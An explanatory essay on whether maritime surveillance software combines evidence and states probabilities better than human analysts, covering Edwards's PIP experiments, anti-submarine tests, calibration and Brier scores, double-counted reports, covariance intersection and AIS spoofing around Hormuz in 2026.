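When nobody can check the tips, the model estimates the departure time and the informant's reliability together. A serious weakness is that it counts a repeated tip as new evidence even when the informant has learned nothing new. Suppose a new informant with an estimated reliability of 50% names one of four possible departure times, then sends the same tip again. By Zlatsin's formulas, his estimated reliability rises to about 63% and the probability of the time he named rises to 75%. These increases make sense if he learned the time from two separate people, but not if he was repeating one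 rumour.

Zlatsin tested his method against several versions of Dempster-Shafer theory in a simulation where an informant gave up to 30 tips, each naming three of nine possible departure times. Most methods did about equally well. Bayes' rule was at or near the top in every setting, even when the informant's wrong guesses favoured certain times, which broke one of the rule's assumptions. All the methods did poorly when the informant was both unreliable and biased.

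A version that averaged the tips picked the right time about as often as the others, but the average probability it gave that time never rose above about 18%, however many tips arrived. Its output would be good enough for an operator deciding only where to send the aircraft, but it would badly mislead one deciding whether the flight was worth the fuel.

Zlatsin had no real tips to test the model with, and the thesis explicitly excludes intentions. The model assumes the boat is smuggling and estimates when it left and where it is. A task force could use it to plan a search, but not to decide whether a fishing boat is innocent.

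Other researchers add human reports to a general measure of danger. In a University of Ottawa thesis, *Soft Data-Augmented Risk Assessment and Automated Course of Action Generation*, Plachkov (2016) used written reports of incidents at sea to estimate how hostile a region is and how much distress a vessel is in, in scenarios around Malaysia, Singapore and Bangladesh. A coastguard can use these estimates to identify ships that may need help, but they don't give the probability that a ship's crew has a particular purpose.

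### What a language model's percentage means

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can read material that these networks can't use directly, such as a port agent's email, a radio transcript or a page of AIS history. It can then write an assessment in seconds, such as "The tanker is probably conducting an illicit transfer (80%)."

The 80% resembles the output of a Bayesian network, but the model produced it differently. A language model works by calculating probabilities for the next piece of text. Unless something makes it do so, it does not list the possible explanations (illegal transfer, legal transfer, breakdown, waiting for orders) and apply Bayes' rule to them. If an analyst asked about each explanation separately, the answers might be 80%, 40%, 30% and 20%. These add up to 170%, so they cannot all be right if only one explanation is true.

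Hwang and colleagues asked a small open language model, Qwen3-8B, to score from 0 to 1 how plausible an anomaly would be at each point on a ship's track. They regarded the scores as uncalibrated, so they rescaled them within each stretch of track and used them only to choose where to insert artificial anomalies and how large to make them. Fixed equations created the anomalies and the labels. *AIS-LLM* (2025) describes a language-model system that detects anomalies and explains its forecasts, but its anomaly test measured precision and recall on artificially altered normal tracks, which doesn't test calibration.

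A written explanation doesn't settle this either, because it may list an AIS gap, a meeting and an old sanctions report as reasons without showing how much each one contributed or whether two of them came from the same source. An analyst who doubts the 40% figure for fishermen can change it in the smuggling network and see how the answer changes, but if she doubts a written explanation, she can only ask for another one.

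The network's computed percentage isn't automatically better than a language model's estimate. The 43% in the smuggling example came from invented inputs, and a real network with poor expert estimates might do worse than a language model that has read thousands of case reports. A current language model can also do the calculation if asked to state the explanations, priors and likelihoods. Its percentage would then have the same standing as the network's, provided the analyst can see the inputs and the model really used them to reach the answer.

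A sensible arrangement would use a language model to turn free text into entries that record who reported what, when, and from which source. A Bayesian network would then weigh those entries. Any mistake the language model made in reading the text would still affect the result, so each entry would need a link to the original sentence, and an analyst would have to check the entries that changed the result most.

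## Whether software combines evidence better than analysts do

In the early 1960s, before AIS existed, Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, proposed that people and computers split the work of weighing evidence. An expert would estimate the likelihood ratio of each report, and a computer would combine the ratios by Bayes' rule. Edwards called this probabilistic information processing, or PIP.

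Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, divided a decision into 13 steps and gave only three of them to machines alone, all of them arithmetic. People would still list the possible explanations, choose the sources and judge each report. Today's tracking software also calculates the likelihoods, using a sensor's measured errors. Edwards agreed that counts of how often a report goes with each explanation are better than an expert's estimates, but he doubted that military commands would have many such counts. Evidence for probabilistic information processing (PIP) therefore supports letting machines combine reports, but doesn't show that they judge a single report better than an expert does.

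### An imaginary war in 1975

*Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) presents the main test of the idea, which Edwards had described at length in his 1966 report. Students played Pentagon duty officers in an invented version of 1975 and compared each of five possible wars, such as a Chinese attack on Japan, with continued peace. The researchers taught them the invented world's history and sensors for about ten hours, gave them a hard exam and kept the top scorers, 34 of whom finished.

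Each student worked through 18 scenarios of 60 reports. The reports came from early-warning radar, photographic satellites, and an intelligence service of spies and diplomats. In one, two squadrons of submarines left Vladivostok, probably on exercise, though the force was unusually large. The researchers deliberately made most reports nearly meaningless on their own, because any system does well with good evidence. All the students started at odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace over each war. They differed only in how they answered:

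| System | What the student gave after each report | Who combined the reports | Odds when PIP reached 99:1 for war | Odds when PIP reached 99:1 for peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | A likelihood ratio for each war against peace | Computer | 99:1 for war | 99:1 for peace |
| POP | The current odds of each war against peace | Student | 4.0:1 for war | 11.9:1 for peace |
| PUP | The current probability of each war | Student | 4.6:1 for war | 7.7:1 for peace |
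| PEP | A fair price for insurance against each war | Student | 1.9:1 for war | 6.6:1 for peace |

The 1968 paper reports odds of 4.5:1 for the best of the systems compared with PIP. Edwards designed PEP to resemble the usual practice, in which a commander reads the reports and decides what to do.

The four groups largely agreed on which way the evidence pointed, but not on how strongly. Evidence that led to a 99% probability of war in the PIP group led to 82% in PUP and 66% in PEP. The gap came from how the groups treated weak reports. Ten reports that are each 1.5 times likelier before a war than in peacetime multiply the odds by 58, which turns 5 to 1 against war into nearly 12 to 1 for it. A student who dismisses each report as too weak to matter still has odds of 5 to 1 against. On average, a PIP student gave about 105 likelihood ratios of two or more in 5,400 judgments, while students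 in the other groups changed their odds by a factor of two or more only 10 to 16 times.

PIP's stronger odds weren't necessarily better. The wars were fictional, so no scenario had a right answer, and Edwards scored a system as better if it reached the shared conclusion on less evidence. An overconfident system would also do well on that test. If a student overrated each of the 60 reports by 5%, the errors would multiply to a factor of about 19, and PIP's 99 to 1 should have been about 5 to 1, close to what POP and PUP gave. Such a consistent error is unlikely because the students rated most reports as neutral, but the experiment can't rule it out.

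Lawrence Phillips, one of Edwards's colleagues, ran a smaller experiment that used pairs of letters as evidence and had right answers to compare against. PIP came far closer to those answers than POP did, and it erred in both directions. This is better evidence that the computer's odds were more accurate, although letters are much simpler to judge than spies' reports.

Edwards also admitted that the design favoured PIP, because his team had chosen reports that were mostly unrelated to one another. Related reports are harder to combine. He gives the example of a left-handed murder suspect and a fatal blow that came from the left. Neither fact means much without the other, so software that evaluates them separately underestimates their combined weight.

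In another of Edwards's experiments, six students estimated likelihood ratios while watching the computer's running conclusion, and five did so without seeing it. Evidence that led the students who couldn't see the conclusion to multiply the odds by 100 led those who could to multiply them by only about 20. Edwards thought the students who could see it were partly choosing ratios that would bring it to what they believed, instead of judging the new report. The groups were tiny, but the same problem seems likely to arise on any watch floor where analysts assess a new contact while the common operational picture already shows the fused track.

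### Why people revise their beliefs too little

Edwards designed PIP to avoid what psychologists call conservatism, the tendency to change one's mind less than the evidence justifies. In the simplest experiment, researchers drew poker chips from a bag that held either 60% blue and 40% red or the reverse. Once one colour led by 25 chips, the probability that the bag held mostly that colour exceeded 99.99%, but people estimated 80 to 90%. In a more complicated task, people estimated 50 to 75% when the correct probability was 95%, and 15% when it was 1%. Paying them for accuracy reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

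Whether software does better depends on why analysts' probability estimates are wrong. If analysts misjudge individual reports, probabilistic information processing (PIP) will have the same error, because people still judge each report. If they judge each report correctly but combine the reports badly, software can fix that. Analysts may also reach the right conclusion but avoid stating an extreme probability, which matters less if they would have sent the patrol boat anyway.

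A study of nurses suggests that misjudged reports are not the whole explanation. The nurses estimated likelihood ratios for signs that a patient might have a particular condition after surgery, then estimated the probability of the condition. Multiplying a nurse's own ratios gave considerably stronger odds than her stated probability implied. In another study, researchers at the System Development Corporation found that PIP beat unaided judgment at working out which of three targets an enemy was bombing, but when they made the task more complicated, PIP did slightly worse.

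Winkler and Murphy, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results*, raised a more basic objection, that conservatism may be a product of the laboratory. Draws of poker chips are independent, the bag never changes, and nobody misreports the colour. Real reports often repeat one another, describe a situation that has since changed, or come from unreliable people. Someone used to such reports might sensibly discount each new one, and would then look too cautious when judging a bag of chips.

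Suppose three reports each triple the odds that a tanker is transferring illegal cargo, and the odds start at 1 to 1. If the reports are independent, the odds become 27 to 1, or 96%. If all three repeat the same AIS message, the odds should be 3 to 1, or 75%. A program that treats the reports as independent gives 96% either way, so it is badly overconfident when they repeat one message. An analyst who says 80% without checking is nearly right in that case but too cautious if the reports are independent.

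Winkler and Murphy note that researchers who made their tasks more realistic often found less conservatism, or none. They also quote the psychologist David Schum, who found that people were most conservative when the evidence was strong and revised their beliefs too much when it was weak. Most of the evidence about a ship's intentions is weak, so analysts may be overreacting to it. That would still be a reason to use software, but Edwards's reason was that people revise their beliefs too little.

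### Naval officers against an optimal model

Edwards wrote in 1966 that two groups studying Bayesian systems for anti-submarine warfare were getting highly favourable results, but the details were classified. *Human cognitive performance in antisubmarine warfare* (Wohl, Serfaty and colleagues, 1988) reported an unclassified test with people who knew the work, which partly answers Winkler and Murphy's objection.

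Twenty experienced naval personnel did the job of the officer who directs anti-submarine defence for a group of warships. In each of four scenarios, they had 12 sonar contacts and three enemy submarines, and had to work out where the submarines were, how they were moving and how likely each possible track was. The sonar was passive (it only listened) and picked up sound that had travelled through deep water and returned towards the surface far away. This lets a ship hear a distant submarine, but the submarine's possible location can be a long, thin area.

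The researchers compared the officers with a mathematical model that combined the same contacts optimally, and the model did better every time.

The number of ways to match contacts to vessels probably explains part of the software's advantage. If each of 12 contacts could have come from any of three submarines, there are 531,441 possible assignments. A computer can discard the impossible ones and compare the rest, while a person has to settle on a few early.

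Wohl and colleagues then added human limits to the model to make it behave more like an officer, taking some from psychology and others from observing the people they tested. Four years earlier, Alexandridis, Entin and colleagues (1984), in *Cognitive Simulation of an Anti-Submarine Warfare Commander's Tactical Decision Process*, had built a version with three such limits: limited short-term memory, errors in handling probabilities, and choices that depended on how threatening a submarine seemed. The last of these affects where a commander sends aircraft more than how well he combines contacts, and it may be deliberate. A commander who sends an aircraft after a less probable but more dangerous submarine may be making a sensible decision with a poor estimate, or a poor decision with a good estimate.

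The test also favored the model, because the designer of a simulation can give it the size of the sonar's errors and the way submarines move, while software on a real ship has to estimate both. The result shows that experienced officers left a good deal of information unused and that a program with the right assumptions could use it. It doesn't show how much of the program's advantage would remain if its assumptions were wrong.

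### Formulas against experts

The broadest evidence comes from outside the military. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions that clinicians made by judgment with predictions made by formula, and other researchers have since repeated the comparison in many fields. Lecture notes from the University of Minnesota summarise a review of 136 such studies that William Grove and colleagues published in 2000:

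- the formula did better in 63 studies
- the two did about equally well in 65
- the experts did better in eight

Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces part of a 1996 preface in which Meehl says experts did better than statistical methods in no more than 5% of the studies, though eight in 136 is nearer 6%.

The formula's advantage was usually small. The effect size was 0.2, conventionally considered small, when the experts had interviewed the person concerned, and only 0.07 when they had not. Interviews therefore seem to have made the experts' predictions worse relative to the formula's. Training and experience made no measurable difference to the gap. These results are a reason to doubt that a watch officer can tell an honest master from a smuggler by talking to him on the radio.

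But a formula needs past cases with known outcomes, which a hospital usually has and a navy judging intent usually lacks. A sanctions-evading crew might also study the formula to defeat it, which patients don't normally do. In most of the studies, the experts matched or beat the formula. On this evidence, a service with good records should expect software to match its analysts or do slightly better, at lower cost and without fatigue.

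### Minotaur and track management

Neither the students nor the officers used a system in service. Minotaur comes closest to the kind of software at issue. It already combines detections for US Coast Guard aircraft, and the US Navy has been fitting it to its P-8A Poseidon patrol aircraft and MH-60R Seahawk helicopters.

The Navy asked the Naval Postgraduate School how much data fusion would improve its missions. In *Modeling the Operational Value of Data Fusion on ASW and Other Missions*, Miller, Blais and Green (2020) hypothesize that Minotaur would give crews a more accurate picture and cut the time needed to identify contacts, but they did not measure either effect. Existing measurements were in classified reports they couldn't get during the pandemic. Operators told them the algorithms were reliable when the system was working well.

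Miller and colleagues proposed a simulation instead. Two crews would fly the same mission against the same enemy, one combining its sensor data by hand and the other using Minotaur. The simulation would represent Minotaur as an imaginary "super sensor" with a long range and a very low error rate. This simulation can show how much accurate fusion would help, but it can't show that Minotaur is accurate, because the people running it choose that accuracy. They recognized this problem and recommended trying many accuracy values, then using whichever matched the results of real exercises.

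Minotaur attaches AIS and other reports to radar tracks of surface ships. It does not combine the sensors used to hunt submarines. In an anti-submarine search, it would help by quickly identifying merchant ships and fishing boats, so that the crew could stop treating them as possible submarines.

Manual fusion is also a weaker baseline than it sounds, because crews do not always do it. Helicopter operators told the researchers that during a submarine hunt they are normally too busy to collect and combine radar intercepts at all.

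In *COTS AI/ML Technology for Data Fusion and Track Management*, a poster from the same school, Garza (2022) asked whether the Navy could use commercial software to manage its tracks. The project added a component to a Kalman filter that learned from the sensors' past errors to improve the filter's predictions. The training data came from a simulation, and Garza suggests only that the models might work in the real world in future. Garza compares the modified filter with an ordinary one, so the poster offers no evidence about analysts. In its request for new tracking software, reprinted by G2Xchange, the Navy states that no existing commercial technology can meet the need.

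No known public test from 2025 or 2026 has scored both analysts and Minotaur or track-management software on the same reports. Seapower's *Enhancing the Maritime Patrol Operational Picture* describes a test in which an upgraded P-8A, whose new equipment includes Minotaur, connected to a data-sharing hub called Labyrinth. The connection lets the aircraft share tracks, whether or not they are correct. Navy STP writes that MSA-DARK, the Navy's alerting prototype, had demonstrated "operational value" before the Navy gave it a third contract in 2024, but a contract award doesn't measure the prototype against the people who do the work now.

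Better evidence may well be classified. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, issued a classified report in May 2025 on the MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone that supplies track data. DOT&E also reports that in fiscal year 2025 the Navy kept fielding new versions of the drone without operational testing.

A fair test would not be hard to design. Miller and colleagues suggest comparing the crew's picture with the true positions every 15 minutes and recording what share of the 61 ships and submarines in the scenario it includes and how far off the positions are. An analyst and a program could be scored the same way on one recorded flight. But Miller and colleagues also found that P-8 crews saved their recordings only while they had space, then erased the oldest mission and reused the tape, so at least in 2020 the Navy was regularly deleting evidence that could settle the question.

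### What analysts add

Miller and colleagues quote an expert with 35 years in the field who says "true fusion still really only happens in the mind". He may be right that analysts contribute something the software lacks, but it helps to specify what.

The best-supported reason an analyst might outperform the software is extra information. In the eight studies where experts beat the formula, the only consistent feature was that the experts had more data. An analyst may know from a port agent that a tanker has a cracked pump, which would explain a two-hour stop better than anything in its track. A service can often give the software the same information by entering the agent's message as another report. Edwards similarly suggested that the senior officer in his system, who could overrule its conclusions, might work better as another source of information. Where secrecy rules keep a source out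 of the software, the analyst still has the advantage.

A new explanation is harder to supply. Edwards wrote that PIP "cannot invent hypotheses", and that unaided human judgment would have to provide them. Suppose a program watching a small boat considers only fishing (95%) and smuggling (5%). The boat spends a night going slowly back and forth above an undersea cable, which a fishing boat would do on 2% of nights and a smuggler on 1%. The program concludes that it is fishing, with a probability of 97%. If an analyst adds the possibility that the boat is surveying the cable, gives it a prior of 1% taken from fishing, and expects a survey boat to behave like this on 60% of nights, the answer changes:

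| Explanation | Prior | Chance of this behaviour | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 94% | 2% | 74% |
| Smuggling | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Surveying the cable | 1% | 60% | 24% |

One chance in four of a survey is probably enough to send a patrol boat.

Software can't easily detect that an explanation is missing, either. An alarm for reports that are improbable under every explanation on the list would go off for almost any detailed report. Edwards's team found this with an invented report about a cake at a diplomatic reception. Saying that the cake was decorated with candied edelweiss instead of candied flowers made the report less probable under every hypothesis, though the detail had nothing to do with war. The team therefore asked for ratios of these probabilities, which leave out irrelevant detail but only compare explanations already on the list.

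Analysts don't reliably think of the right explanation. In the Cold War, only a few of them worked out what the Soviet navy was for. Software also no longer needs a person to supply the explanation, because a current language model can suggest a cable survey when asked what else the boat might be doing. It is an open question how often a model would suggest the right explanation for a strange ship, compared with an experienced analyst.

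Deception is a special case of the same problem. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence* (2023) assumes that an adversary can at least partly control sensor data. In one scenario that Miller and colleagues designed, enemy decoys transmit signals like those of missile ships. If a decoy copies the radar perfectly, every detection is equally likely from a warship and a decoy, so even a hundred detections leave the odds between them unchanged. But if the software's list of possibilities omits decoys, the same detections push its estimated probability of a warship towards 1.

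An analyst might doubt that a contact is a warship on a secret mission because it transmits so freely. Software can make the same inference if someone has told it how often real warships transmit. Miller and colleagues expect fusion to help against decoys, because a decoy that imitates one signal may fail to imitate others, and a crew that combines its sensor data by hand has little time to check them all. If they are right, it is best for analysts to list the possible tricks and for the software to test each one against the data from every sensor.

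### Locating, identifying and judging intent

Premise 2 is strongest for locating ships and submarines, because Wohl and colleagues tested it directly with experienced people and because location errors are the easiest to measure. The remaining doubt is whether the software's assumptions about movement hold. They would be wrong for a tanker that turns as soon as it goes silent.

The evidence that software can identify ships at least as well as analysts is indirect. The general research gives some reason to expect this where a service keeps photographs and boarding records, because they provide the known outcomes that a formula needs. But none of these studies compared software with analysts at naming a ship, and a crew that broadcasts another vessel's identity can mislead both.

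The evidence that software does better is weakest for judging intent, although the most famous experiment tested this. Edwards's students estimated whether governments meant to go to war, and PIP drew more certain conclusions from their judgments than they did themselves. Nobody could check whether its answers were closer to the truth, because the governments were fictional. A coastguard that used the method on smugglers would face the same difficulty with every boat it didn't board. It could reasonably let software do the multiplication, but it would have no proof that the result was better than its analysts' judgment.

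## When the machine's probabilities can be trusted

Premise 3 is that commanders can trust the software's probabilities in real conditions as well as in tests. Checking this means measuring the software's calibration, or how closely its stated probabilities match how often it is right. This takes simple arithmetic and a record of which past identifications were correct.

### Ten identifications

Suppose two invented programs, Gull and Tern, each put a name to the same ten dark vessels, and a patrol aircraft later photographs all ten. The programs choose the same names, six of them right, but attach different probabilities:

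| Vessel | Name right? | Gull's probability | Squared error | Tern's probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 2 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 3 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 4 | No | 90% | 0.81 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 5 | No | 90% | 0.81 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 6 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 7 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 8 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 40% | 0.36 |
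| 9 | No | 60% | 0.36 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 10 | No | 60% | 0.36 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.285 | | 0.200 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always gives 50% scores 0.25, which is better than Gull's score.

A reliability table sorts the same ten cases by the probability stated:

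| Program | Stated probability | Identifications | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Gull | 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Tern | 80% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Tern | 40% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Gull and Tern are both 60% accurate, so a test of accuracy alone can't tell them apart. But the names Gull gave a 90% probability were right no more often than those it gave 60%, while Tern's probabilities match how often its names were right. A program can sensibly put forward a name at 40% if every other candidate is less likely.

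Calibration isn't enough either. A program that gave 60% to all ten names would be perfectly calibrated, but it would be no help in choosing which ship to photograph first. The Brier score takes account of both qualities:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share that were right. Resolution measures how far the groups' shares differ from the overall rate of 60%. Each program's score is its calibration error minus its resolution plus the base uncertainty, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both. Gull scores 0.045 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.285, and Tern scores 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20.

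Ten ships are too few to show whether a program's probabilities can be trusted. If its 90% claims were calibrated, it would still get three or fewer out of five right about one time in twelve. With a hundred such claims, chance alone would rarely bring the number right below 84, so a count of 75 would be strong evidence that the program is overconfident.

### Scores and probabilities

A confidence score can be useful without being a probability. If identifications with higher scores are correct more often, the watch can check the low-scoring ones first. But the score can mislead anyone who reads it as a frequency, for example by assuming that 90% of identifications scored 0.9 are correct.

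An undated sponsored article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, written by two employees of the contractor Booz Allen, describes a hypothetical system that rates a contact as 99.99% likely to be man-made, 95% likely to be a Chinese submarine and 85% likely to be of the Han class. These figures are consistent with one another, since a narrower claim can't be more probable than a broader one that contains it. The article proposes weighting each algorithm partly by its record in similar situations and merging the results with those of other sensors, which it says would give the commander "a far more accurate score". It doesn't report how often contacts rated 85% likely to be Han-class submarines turned out to be so. Several of the algorithms would be working on the same sonar data, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between separate sensors.

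A service can turn a score into a probability by checking how often past identifications with that score were correct. If the names Gull scored at 90% had been right 60% of the time over several hundred cases, the display should show 60%. This correction takes little computation and often works well, but it is reliable only while new cases resemble the old ones.

Position errors are easier to check, because each new contact can be compared with the last prediction. Software can square the gap between the contact and the prediction, divide by the variance it expected, and average the result over many contacts. In two dimensions the average should be about 2. If it is 8, the real errors are twice as large as the software estimates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends running this check continuously, and treating a persistent deviation as a sign that the engineers have overlooked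 some correlation, timing error or wrong noise figure. At sea, though, the check can miss overconfidence, because the gate has already thrown out contacts that are far from the prediction. A badly overconfident tracker may lose the ship, start a second track for it, and still pass the check on the contacts it kept.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the earlier tanker example, the measured lengths of two ships raised the probability that ship B was the tanker to 87%. If the software receives those measurements again and treats them as new, it multiplies the weights by the same ratios a second time. Ship B's weight rises from 1.31 to about 7.1, ship A's falls to almost nothing, and B's probability becomes 98.5%. A third pass makes it 99.7%. The stated chance of a mistake has then fallen from about one in eight to one in 400 without any new measurements.

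This can happen without anybody making an obvious error. A coastal headquarters concludes that B is probably the tanker and sends the track to the fleet. The fleet adds it to its picture under a new track number and shares it with an ally, which then sends the coastal headquarters a message about a probable tanker, 185 metres long. The message has a different sender, a later time and a different number, so the coastal software treats it as a new report.

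Position estimates have the same problem. Standard fusion adds up the information in two estimates, so merging an estimate with a copy of itself halves the variance, as *State Estimation* (2026) points out. It also describes two estimators that repeatedly exchange and merge their results. If both start with the same position estimate, with a standard deviation of 2 miles, six exchanges reduce the variance to a twenty-first of its original value and the standard deviation to 0.44 miles. A helicopter crew searching an area based on that figure would probably be looking in the wrong place.

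Two tracks can share errors even when neither is a copy of the other. If two stations are following a ship and it turns during a gap in coverage, both motion models predict that it kept going straight, and both predictions are wrong in the same direction.

One protection is covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997 for cases in which nobody knows how far two estimates overlap. Ahmed and Frémont (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario*, give it in this form, where P₁ and P₂ are the variances of the two estimates, x₁ and x₂:

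1 ÷ P = ω ÷ P₁ + (1 − ω) ÷ P₂

x = P × (ω x₁ ÷ P₁ + (1 − ω) x₂ ÷ P₂)

The software picks the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that leaves the smallest region of uncertainty. Because the two weights, ω and 1 − ω, add up to one, merging an estimate with its own copy changes nothing.

Covariance intersection still helps when two estimates are precise about different things. Suppose one station knows a ship's position to within 1 mile north–south and 4 miles east–west, and another has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives an uncertainty of 1.4 miles in both directions. Standard fusion gives 0.97 miles, which is right if the stations' errors are independent and too small if they share some of the same errors.

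*Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026) reports a simulated test of this. As the researchers increased the overlap between two tracks' errors, fusion that assumed independence became increasingly overconfident, and the true position fell outside its stated region more often. Covariance intersection avoided this, as did averaging the two positions and the two variances. Ahmed and Frémont used covariance intersection to merge three drones' tracks of floating containers in a simulation, with median errors of 2.2 to 4.7 metres.

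*State Estimation* defines an estimate as consistent if its stated variance is no smaller than the true one, so a consistent estimate can still greatly overstate the uncertainty. Covariance intersection guarantees a consistent result if its inputs are consistent, but the resulting search areas are sometimes larger than necessary. It can't correct an overconfident input, and it applies to positions, so identity probabilities need a similar rule of their own.

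Labelling every report permanently with its sensor and time of measurement addresses the cause, because the coastal software can then detect that the ally's 185 metres came from its own satellite image and discard it. Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck (2021), in *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions*, present an algorithm that tracks the dependencies between estimates as they pass around a network with no central hub. Because this tracking takes memory and bandwidth, they also put limits on some of the dependencies instead of recording them all. A simpler step, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* favours where possible, is for stations to exchange the information each new measurement added instead of their finished conclusions.

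Labels showing where data came from help only if they trace it to its original source. *Signals in the Swarm*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, looked for Chinese fishing boats acting for the state near Taiwan. It narrowed 11,895 AIS identities from 2024 to 315 Chinese fishing vessels, then flagged 128 that spent a lot of time in military drill zones and little in fishing grounds. It treats AIS tracks, maps of the drill zones, and fishing-effort data from the organisation Global Fishing Watch as three independent sources that make coincidence less likely. But Global Fishing Watch derives fishing effort from AIS, so two of the three sources miss boats that fish with their transponders off. If many boats do this in one area, it will look empty of fishing, and a boat that does broadcast there will look suspicious.

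The list of 128 may also count one vessel up to 11 times. The researchers linked 11 of the AIS identities to a single case, which they thought was either one vessel switching identities or a small fleet sharing them. All 11 met one of the two tests for suspicion.

### An explanation missing from the list

On 22 November 2026, nine months into the war between the United States and Iran, ship-tracking sites showed a loaded Iranian supertanker, the Khat Shekan, apparently leaving the Persian Gulf for China. By the next day its signals placed it beyond the American warships blockading Iran. According to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), analysts think the position is very likely fake and the ship may not exist. It has no IMO number, the identifier a ship keeps for its whole working life, and no recorded voyages before that weekend. Several tracking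 services have no record of it.

If a program considers only two explanations for the signals, that the tanker has run the blockade or that it has turned back, each new position shifts probability from one to the other, and the two always add up to 100%. Adding a third explanation, that the ship doesn't exist, changes the answer even if its starting probability is very small. Suppose one new AIS identity in a thousand is fake, fake ships never have an IMO number or a history, and one real supertanker in 100,000 lacks both. The odds that the Khat Shekan, which lacks both, is fake are then about 100 to 1.

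Omissions like this make every other probability too high. If the true explanation is missing from the list in a tenth of cases, claims of 95% that would otherwise be well calibrated will be true only about 86% of the time. In the tanker calculation, the "neither" entry covered a tanker that was in the area but that the satellite missed, but not one that had turned and left. Giving such a departure a prior of 20% lowers ship B's probability from 87% to about 75%.

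Engineers can add an entry for "something else", but they have to decide how probable it is and what reports it would produce. The best guide is the service's own record of boarded ships that turned out to be something nobody had listed. A service with no such record has to guess, and a guess of 5% is better than leaving the entry out, which sets the probability to 0%.

### When the traffic changes

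The Strait of Hormuz in 2026 shows how quickly a model of normal traffic can go out of date. The *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) for 28 August, from United Kingdom Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), reports 204 passages through the strait in a week, less than a quarter of the pre-war level. Only 59 of those ships appeared on AIS, and none of them used the marked traffic lanes. They passed to the north, near Iran, or to the south, near Oman. A program that had learned the pre-war lanes would have flagged all 59 as abnormal.

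AIS silence is also weaker evidence of smuggling than it was before the war. The authorities have warned that ships broadcasting AIS in the strait run a higher risk of attack, so most crews now have a good reason to switch it off. Suppose that one ship in 21 is a smuggler, and that before the war 50% of smugglers and 10% of honest ships went silent. A silent ship then had a 20% probability of being a smuggler. If 80% of smugglers and 70% of honest ships now go silent, the probability is about 5%. Software that still uses the old figures will give about four times the correct probability for every silent ship, and patrol boats acting on its alerts will pursue crews who are heeding the warning.

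The sensors can change while the traffic stays the same. The *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) for 7 August gave 39 passages a week, about 4% of normal. Most of the jump to 204 three weeks later came from a new source, American reports of ships that the US Navy was helping through without AIS. A program trained on the weekly totals would have learned that traffic had multiplied by five. New radars, better satellite receivers and software updates can cause smaller jumps of the same kind, and a likelihood measured on the old equipment is wrong for the new.

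Retraining helps, as it did with the seasonal fishing patterns off Brittany, but it requires recent data that someone has labelled. A service can at least update its reliability table every month. If the share of correct answers among the system's 90% claims falls from 88% to 70%, something has changed, and the system should show 70% for those claims until engineers find the cause.

### False signals

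False positions are now routine in the data from some seas. In the first three days of the Iran war, from 28 February 2026, satellite-navigation interference affected 655 cargo-carrying ships in 1,735 events, most of them lasting three to four hours, according to Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf*. UKMTO counted 26,358 anomalous AIS positions in its region in the last week of August. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that interference was still affecting up to 1,000 ships a day near Hormuz in mid-November.

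Northern Europe has the problem too. Fourteen Baltic and North Sea states jointly warned of it in January 2026, according to the website benborges.xyz (2026). The Royal Navy (2025) reported that GPS jamming affected the frigate HMS Somerset and nearby civilian ships while Somerset was shadowing the Russian research ship Yantar.

Most of those crews were victims of the interference, but others send false AIS data deliberately. Windward, a ship-tracking company, reported that a Chinese research vessel had held station inside the Philippines' economic zone since 22 September 2026 while its AIS gave a position elsewhere, according to MarineLink's *Windward Maritime Report* (2026). Attackers in the Strait of Hormuz have also broadcast signals for nonexistent ships close to a real ship's course to make its crew turn or change speed. BIMCO, the shipowners' association, therefore advises masters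 in its *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026) to put radar and their own eyes ahead of AIS.

A crew can also deceive the system without sending a false signal. If they know roughly what sets off alerts, they can move in ways that avoid them, so the absence of an alert becomes weaker evidence that a ship is honest. Suppose a program flags 80% of smugglers and 5% of honest ships in tests. If one ship in 21 is a smuggler, a ship that raises no alert has about a 1% chance of being one. If smugglers adapt until the program flags only 30% of them, analysts will see fewer alerts, but the chance that an unflagged ship is a smuggler will rise to about 3.5%.

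An adversary might also corrupt the training data so that the software learns the wrong idea of what is normal. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said the Pentagon is spending "a good bit of time and energy" on protecting its data sets from attack by AI agents, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*.

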